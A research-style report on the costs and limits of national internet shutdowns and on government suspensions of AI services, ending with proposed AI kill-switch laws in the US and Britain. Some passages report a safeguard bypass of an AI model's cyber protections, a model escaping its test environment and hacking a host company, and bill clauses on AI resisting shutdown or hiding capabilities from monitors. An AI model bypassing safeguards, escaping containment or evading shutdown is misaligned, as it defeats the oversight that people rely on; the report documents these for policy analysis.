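Deloitte's figures differ because the average highly connected country in its analysis has a GDP of $43,500 per person, while Iran's is about $4,000. A loss of $217 million a day would be more than a fifth of Iran's daily output, which is hard to believe. Scaling by GDP is the better choice for a poorer country. Media Rights Agenda's *Economic Impact of Internet Disruptions, by GNI* reports that Deloitte's analysis implied a loss of just under $0.5 million a day for Ethiopia, less than a tenth of what scaling by population would give.

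West's direct loss is $3.5 billion, compared with $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion from Deloitte. West assumes that the whole digital economy stops, which overstates the loss for a country whose domestic network keeps running. His result also depends heavily on the inputs. Using the GDP of $452 billion and digital share of up to 6.5% from research cited by bne IntelliNews would roughly double the loss to $80 million a day.

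Neither method separates lost business from postponed business. Someone who cannot order a phone online may buy it a week later, but a florist who cannot take orders just before Mother's Day loses those sales for good. The longer a shutdown lasts, the less people can postpone. An official at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce said after the reopening that businesses could not recover their losses, according to Arab Times' *Iran Official Says Internet Shutdown Losses Cannot Be Recovered* (2026).

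Official output figures may also omit much of the informal economy. Only about 3% of the two to three million people who work in Iran's digital economy have insurance, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*, so many probably work informally. A fixed daily rate also cannot account for losses that continue after service returns, when some firms have closed, skilled workers have emigrated and investors no longer trust the network.

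### What people in Iran said it cost

The table below lists the main estimates by who made them. The January estimates come from Şanlı's *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily* (2026), Baghishov's *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts* (2026) and Fox News. The spring estimates come from RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*, Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* and bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026). The communications ministry's figures for lost revenue are in Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War*.

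| Who made the estimate | Shutdown | Loss per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali Hakim-Javadi, Iran Computer Engineers Organization | 8 to 25 January | Over $20m | Direct losses, mainly digital and IT firms |
| Sattar Hashemi, communications minister | 8 to 25 January | 5 trillion tomans ($32m to $50m) | Wider economy |
| Simon Migliano, privacy analyst | 8 to 25 January | $37.4m | GDP |
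| Communications ministry | 8 to 25 January (238 hours of it) | About $11m | Digital firms' lost revenue |
| Afshin Kolahi, Iran Chamber of Commerce | Spring | $30m to $40m, or $70m to $80m with indirect losses | Whole economy |
| Abbas Ashtiani, ICT Guild Organization | Spring | $10m to $15m, or $30m to $35m | Direct, indirect and opportunity costs |
| Iran Blockchain Association | Spring (about 70 days) | About $24m to $55m | Digital economy |
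| Communications ministry | Spring (during the war) | $2.2m | Digital firms' lost revenue |

Many of these figures fall between $20 million and $40 million, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Migliano used a NetBlocks calculator that relies partly on West's method, and ASL19 reached $40.6 million by multiplying GDP by the digital economy's share of it. Hashemi's estimate, made in tomans, converts to $32 million, $38 million or $50 million depending on the exchange rate. He put the loss to the core of the digital economy at a tenth of his estimate, but RFE/RL gives $35 million for the core alone.

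Two figures appear for Ashtiani because Iran Daily has quoted him giving both. Migliano puts the total cost of the January blackout at more than $780 million. At his own daily rate, that is the cost of almost 21 days, but the shutdown lasted about 17. In Iran Daily's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran’s digital economy to brink*, an industry representative says no official or definitive figures exist.

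War and unrest also caused some of the economic damage. Online sales fell by 80% at the worst point, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, but people under bombardment would have shopped less even with a working connection.

### Harm that the estimates leave out

None of these methods counts people who could not reach a doctor or an ambulance. In March 2015 the Pakistani authorities cut mobile service within five kilometres of a military parade near Islamabad, and West notes that this affected a major hospital and an airport. In war zones, a shutdown makes it harder for aid workers to deliver supplies and for civilians to find a safe way out, according to Schneier on Security. The Internet Society reports that Sudan's 2013 shutdown also cut off neighbouring Chad, which depended on Sudan for its international connection.

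There seems to be no good estimate of how many people have died because of shutdowns. One would be very difficult to make, because the longest regional shutdowns mostly happen during armed conflicts. The shutdown in Ethiopia's Tigray region, for example, lasted about 819 days, during a war that was itself killing people and destroying services.

### Why did Afghanistan stop after two days when Iran went on for 86?

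The Taliban government's two-day national internet shutdown in September 2025 grounded flights, interrupted banking and cut emergency communications for people still recovering from a major earthquake. Two weeks earlier, the authorities had imposed a more local shutdown, reportedly to prevent "immoral activities". If the national shutdown had the same purpose, that reason still applied two days later, and the government most likely restored access because it found the disruption intolerable. This is an inference from the timing, and disagreement within the Taliban or pressure from abroad might also explain the reversal.

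Iran's government kept more of the country working during the spring shutdown than during January's, when even the domestic network went down. Financial Tribune reports that electronic banking, one-time passwords, messaging, transport and online health services stayed available in the spring because that network was still running. Many large businesses had also moved their databases to data centres inside Iran after January. By the ministry's figures, digital firms' lost revenue fell from roughly $11 million a day in January to $2.2 million a day in the spring.

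The ministry runs the domestic network and had good reason to praise it, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But it also opposed the shutdown, so it had little reason to understate the losses. Its deputy minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said the ministry had repeatedly told policymakers that digital businesses needed a connection under all conditions, according to Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts ‘$335m direct damage’ on IT sector*.

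Exemptions also helped sustain the shutdown by relieving some of the pressure from companies that might otherwise have lobbied for a full reopening. ASL19 reported that in April the Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register for Internet Pro. The exemptions did much less for trade because, as Mehdi Omidvar of Iran's Guilds Chamber argued, a shop with internet access cannot sell online to customers who have none.

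Iran's government also had much more at stake, because its shutdown began as American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader and other senior officials. A government that fears for its survival will accept far greater losses than one trying to enforce morality. Many of the losses fell on people with little influence over the government, including workers in small online businesses. Kolahi said 300,000 to 500,000 of these workers were at risk of losing their jobs, and he asked officials what cost-benefit analysis they had done before ordering the shutdown.

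### Do shutdowns achieve their aims?

A government might accept heavy losses if a shutdown worked. The best-known study of whether they work, Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), suggests that Egypt's 2011 shutdown made matters worse for Mubarak. Hassanpour, a political scientist, found that protests became more dispersed after the authorities cut the internet and mobile phones on 28 January. He argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see what was happening, and that protesters who could not coordinate centrally gathered in their own neighbourhoods.

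The weakness is that larger and more scattered crowds were likely on 28 January even with the phones working, because it was a Friday and organisers had already called for mass demonstrations after midday prayers. This is also a single case, and we can learn little from it about a shutdown that begins before a protest movement has grown.

Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) covered many more cases, drawn from protests and shutdowns across India. He found that shutdowns tended to go with more violence. According to the Internet Society's summary, people replaced peaceful protest with violent tactics that need less coordination. But officials are more likely to order a shutdown where they already expect violence, which could produce the same pattern even if the shutdown had no effect. Comparing the days before and after an order only partly solves this problem, since officials may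 order a shutdown just when they expect violence to rise.

Nepal's ban on social media in September 2025 failed to keep the peace, though the government had not presented it as a measure against protest. On 8 September, mostly young protesters filled the streets of Kathmandu, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. The ban was probably a trigger and not the only cause, because the protesters were also angry about corruption and the killings enraged many more people.

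Iran's shutdown in January is a possible counterexample, because the protests ended and the government survived. But OPB reports that the authorities also killed thousands of people and detained tens of thousands. It is hard to say what the shutdown added, apart from hiding some of this.

The evidence that the spring shutdown helped Iran in the war is no better. Iran's enemies had already used hacked mobile networks and traffic cameras to plan the opening strikes, according to OODA Loop. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has since said that restricting internet access is not an effective solution. He argues that filtering weakens the state's own security by driving so many people to VPNs, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

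The Internet Society, which campaigns against shutdowns, says there is no evidence that they solve the problems they are meant to address. Researchers would struggle to detect a success, because a protest that never grew leaves little to study. Still, nobody seems to have produced good evidence that shutdowns work, and governments continue to order them anyway.

### What sets the limit?

According to Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, 83.1% of national shutdowns between 2019 and 2025 lasted a day or less. The longest in their data lasted 102 days, and RFE/RL mentions one in Libya in 2011 that lasted nearly six months. Freedom House calls Iran's 86-day shutdown a record despite these longer ones, perhaps because it counts only more complete blackouts.

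Governments keep narrower restrictions in place for far longer. Fourteen of the 20 longest shutdowns in the data were regional, and active blocks on particular services had lasted a median of more than 900 days. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre say regional cuts last longer because they cause less economic and reputational damage. This is plausible, but regional cuts also last because the conflicts behind them continue.

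Economic damage does not set a fixed limit on how long a shutdown can last. In January, Hashemi warned that the average internet business could survive a shutdown for about 20 days, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* argued more broadly that the economic damage would limit how long the government could keep a shutdown going. The spring shutdown lasted more than four times Hashemi's 20 days. Business failures did not bring down the government, and the businesses that mattered most to it could often get an exemption.

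Economic damage may still have helped to end the shutdown. Criticism of the losses grew during April and May, after a ceasefire on 8 April had removed the most obvious justification for the shutdown. But the government was divided about reopening, which a hardline member of parliament called illegal. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) describes a gradual and uneven return of access. The government may have been switching to a cheaper form of control that it could keep up for longer.

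Exemptions therefore help a shutdown last longer by reducing the harm it does and sparing the people best placed to demand its end. They work best when the government can separate the services it needs from the ones it wants to stop, as Iran could by the spring and Afghanistan apparently could not. For AI, that separation may be easiest between training and inference. Stopping the training of new models would interrupt few services people already use, so a government could probably sustain it for much longer than a halt to inference.

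## What happened when AI services were actually switched off?

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models worldwide less than five hours after the US Commerce Department ordered it to restrict them. On a smaller scale, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, and Chinese companies turn off some AI features during the national university entrance exam. In each case people lost access to all or part of a service, but there is no evidence that any chips stopped running.

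### From the first warning to the cutoff

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening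 or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

The table below shows what happened on Friday 12 June. The first two entries come from Axios's unnamed sources. The time of the written order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and the time of Amazon's notice from a copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The last entries come from a post by the blogger Willison (2026), also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which includes the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until the model stopped replying.

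| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official |
| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
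| 9:58 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | The script receives an error message |

Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, and about nine hours after the 1 pm call. One person's test cannot show when everyone else lost access, but Axios also put the loss at about 10 pm, as did Herrera and Nolan.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it considered Fable 5 a national-security threat. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account of hours of talks early that day. In both accounts, Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials first asked. The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the directive arrived, with no known penalty. Anthropic complied only after receiving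 a written order that threatened criminal and civil penalties. Some telecom operators also insist on a written order before they cut anyone off.

It is unclear how much of the 4 hours and 38 minutes the engineers needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues kept arguing with officials after learning that the government would impose the controls. Willison's access ended within about a minute, so the last technical step was probably quick.

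### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's case comes mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote in a post that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that any bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

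The directive cited a related but broader risk, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass.

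Anthropic thought the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's, but the company had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion, though Anthropic had shared the report with her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The government has published no technical evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge whether officials knew something that Anthropic's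 tests did not cover.

The order also applied to only one developer. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not as capable as Mythos. Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had then put the company on a national-security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection.

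The government acted about a day after Amazon's warning, before anyone had settled how serious the bypass was. Officials may have to act that quickly in a real emergency, but if they do, they will sometimes stop a model that is not especially dangerous.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the two models, inside or outside the United States. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

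Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, which was much more than the government had formally asked for. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

The cutoff was more precise in another way, because it affected only the two models named in the order. Willison's error message told him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models available.

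The Commerce Department sent its letter only to Anthropic, but customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's notice shows that it revoked access at Anthropic's request. A single order to the developer was therefore enough to withdraw the model from the customers of much larger companies.

### What kept running

This was an access suspension. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and nobody has reported any idle chips. The company probably used the chips that had been serving Fable 5 to run other models, including for the customers it had just redirected. It also kept the weights and offered both models again within three weeks.

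Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have kept running during the suspension. The directive did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using them. During that time, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Some of this work very likely involved running Fable 5, but outsiders could not check.

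### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not have to consult the public first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly.

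The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

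The main legal dispute is over whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A user of Anthropic's service receives answers but never the model's weights. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's own opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not clearly have that power already.

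Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access to a model might eventually give away its technology, because a foreign company could send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the essay notes that programmers can also sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules on deemed exports do not cover that version.

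In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's position more plausible. He argues that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop cyberattack tools. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers. Rozenshtein agrees that the weights are the clearest fit for export law, but a control on them would apply only to foreign employees at Anthropic, not ordinary users.

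The letter's scope is also hard to justify, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

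No court ruled on these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The challenge to the July shutdown in Delhi ended the same way. In both cases, substantial legal doubts did not stop the order from taking effect.

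### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly lifted the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

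The version with fewer safeguards came back first, for users the government had approved. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users at any time. Iran's government also restored access to selected users before everyone else, although for very different reasons.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The restored service included the new classifier, which blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

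In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, and that the letter defines neither condition. Anthropic may therefore find it harder to refuse the next informal request.

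### Italy's ChatGPT block, 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of personal data for ChatGPT in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). The regulator's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the Garante ratified it on 8 April (Garante, 2023, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*).

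Within a day or two, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy and offered refunds to subscribers who had paid in March. The order was about something narrower, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, withdrew the service from everyone the order might cover. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it had complied, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover if it did not, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*.

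The regulator then gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet several conditions, including telling people how it used their data and establishing a legal basis for doing so (Garante's *ChatGPT*). The service returned on 28 April. Italy could not have switched off OpenAI's servers in the United States, but the prospect of a large fine and the loss of a market was evidently enough to make OpenAI comply.

People quickly looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italy with an estimate, based on other countries, of what would have happened without the ban. Google searches about VPNs rose. So did the number of Italians using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides its users' locations. The increase was statistically significant on the first working day after the ban, and use stayed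 high afterwards. Use of Tor's publicly listed entry points barely changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured software developers' output and found that it recovered fairly quickly after the ban began. Developers may have circumvented the ban or switched to other tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, which used OpenAI's technology.

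These figures do not show how many people kept using ChatGPT, because someone may search for a VPN without installing one, or use Tor for another reason. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the ban's effect on developers, found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once ChatGPT was back, which suggests that the ban caused the increase. But the study could not observe who was using a VPN either. It limited its main analysis to the first week because developers who got around the ban would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was.

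### China's exam restrictions

About 13.4 million students took China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2025. During exam hours, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen refused to answer questions about a photo of a test paper and said the service was frozen from 7 to 10 June, according to Fortune (2025). Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, replied that the picture broke its rules. Both apps could still recognise other photos.

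The restrictions returned in 2026. In May, a Doubao representative said the app would stay available but suspend features such as solving problems from photos, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV then reported that major platforms would apply special controls at set times, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses*.

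It is not clear who made the decision. The Asia Business Daily attributes it to the companies, and none of these reports cites a government order. But competitors rarely disable the same popular feature at the same time without coordination, and the announcement on state television makes official involvement more likely. An informal instruction would leave no document for a court or researcher to examine.

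The Chinese restrictions affected far fewer activities than Iraq's nationwide exam shutdowns, because the companies could recognise a picture of an exam question and refuse to answer it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduced cheating. The controls worked only inside each company's app, so a student with access to another model could still have used it.

### How the three cases compare with network shutdowns

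| Case | Speed | Compliance | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 hours 38 minutes from the directive | Refused an informal request, obeyed a written order | No known public access to Fable 5; comparable abilities in other models, according to Anthropic |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A day or two from the order | Obeyed | VPNs and Tor; number of users unknown |
| Chinese exams, 2025 and 2026 | Planned in advance | Several large companies took part; no published order | Not measured |
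| National network shutdowns | Mostly 20 minutes to five hours from first to near-total loss | Nearly always obeyed | In Iran, about 1% to 10%, depending on the shutdown and the measure |

Network shutdowns are timed from the first loss of connection, so the speeds are not directly comparable. Measured that way, Willison lost Fable 5 in about a minute. The Anthropic case is more useful for estimating the whole delay from order to shutdown, because the time of the written order is known.

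Anthropic's suspension was probably harder to evade than a typical network shutdown because it was global. A VPN can make an Italian user appear to be in France, but it can't provide access to a model that the developer no longer offers anywhere. This advantage belongs mainly to the developer's home government. The Garante had authority only over Italy, so users there could keep using ChatGPT if they appeared to be elsewhere. Neither kind of order affects rival models with similar abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could have got the same help from several models that stayed online.

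The high rate of compliance is only limited reassurance, because the companies gave up relatively little. Anthropic lost two new models for less than three weeks and kept selling the others, OpenAI lost one national market for about four weeks, and the Chinese companies lost a feature for a few days. None of them had to stop all its models or abandon an expensive training run.

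## Who could lawfully order AI compute to stop?

At the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a law written for stopping a dangerous AI system. American officials had used export controls against Anthropic in June, and legislators in both countries had proposed more direct powers.

Older communications powers would be of little use. Officials could perhaps disconnect a data centre under section 706 of the US Communications Act or section 132 of Britain's Communications Act, but the chips inside could keep computing.

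### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in the House. According to the text Lieu's office published, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. It would also require companies to maintain the technical means to do so.

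The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at market cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each system separately, it would exempt a new model with no revenue from the year before, such as Claude Fable 5, which was three days old when the Commerce Department restricted it. The wording is ambiguous, but the drafters more likely meant a company's revenue from all its large systems, and the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

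The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside a test. One kind of incident is interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. Another is the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. A third is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The last is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

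Loss of control has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would include an AI agent that ignored an instruction and pursued something trivial. A prediction of danger is not enough to meet the trigger, which requires an actual incident, but a very wide range of events would count as one.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent events. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill would probably cover this, although lawyers could dispute whether it happened outside a test. In the second, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to deal with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would probably not have helped there. Officials feared people would misuse the two models, but nobody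 had reported deaths or damage, and neither model is known to have pursued a goal of its own.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could make the company suspend particular users, end all access, stop inference or shut the system down. None of these measures would require anyone to switch off chips. The bill does not mention training, and it is unclear whether "shut down" would include ending a training run.

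The company would have to preserve the model weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable"; the bill sets no deadline in hours. The government would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection, data from the system or another forensic review. Internet shutdown laws have less need for verification because a failure to comply is obvious.

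The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia within 60 days of the order. The order would have no expiry date.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Fortune cited. That is about $137 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue. A company that depended on one model might find it cheaper to pay than to switch the model off, at least for a while. For a company that barely met the $500 million threshold, the same penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily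 revenue from the systems concerned.

The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which might worry a large developer more than the fine. But a company whose shutdown mechanism failed might escape any penalty. The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which is a long time in an emergency.

The bill binds companies that offer AI systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might qualify where they sell access to large models, but not for renting out chips alone. The Secretary could not use it to give orders to electricity suppliers or the owners of data-centre buildings. If a developer refused to act or had lost control of its systems, the government would need another legal power to have the electricity cut.

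### Other American proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three broader proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

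The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This comes closest to authorising a pause in training. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so it would help little in an emergency before then.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release. The agency could not block a release or require changes, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). An executive order already invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing before release, but they can decline. Another of Warner's bills would require data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report their electricity use and backup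 supplies. Officials planning a power-down would need this information, but the bill would not authorise anyone to order one.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power that would act on the data centre itself, in new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with a campaign group that also supports the American bill, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other sponsors, including two Conservatives.

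The clause, reproduced in full in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks included large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

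Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, give the minister a secure communication line and hold regular emergency exercises. If an operator failed to do so, officials could have closed the premises or turned systems off. The exercises might have been the most useful part, because in past internet shutdowns, preparing and deciding seem to have taken longer than cutting the connection.

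Sobel described the power as broader than it was. On 2 June he told MPs that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). But the clause applied only to AI systems already available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, so it would not have covered a model still in training.

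He also said that any operator served with a direction could go to the High Court immediately (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2026). Under the text, however, operators had that right only after officials had used their enforcement powers. The court could then have cancelled the measures or awarded compensation.

In the debate on 16 June, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already contained a power to direct regulated organisations. He said it could be used, for instance, to make one stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel did not ask for a vote. MPs rejected the three amendments they voted on and passed the bill without a recorded vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

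In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office objected that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against relying on an access suspension in one country, but a much weaker one against a power over data centres, which could stop a dangerous system running in Britain.

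The government also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower national-security measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The cyber security bill was still before Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

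### What the British bill would allow anyway

The power that Narayan mentioned is in clause 43. The Secretary of State could issue a direction when an actual or threatened compromise of a regulated organisation's network and information systems put national security at risk. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. Narayan told the committee that the list of requirements a direction could impose, which includes removing or disabling goods and facilities, was deliberately open-ended (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026).

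The power could extend to large data centres, because the bill regulates them. But it is better suited to protecting a threatened organisation than to stopping the AI system that threatens it. If a minister made an electricity company stop using a model, the model would keep running for everyone else. A training run that worked as its developer intended would hardly count as a compromise of the developer's systems, even if the result were dangerous. It is also unclear whether the bill would regulate every AI developer.

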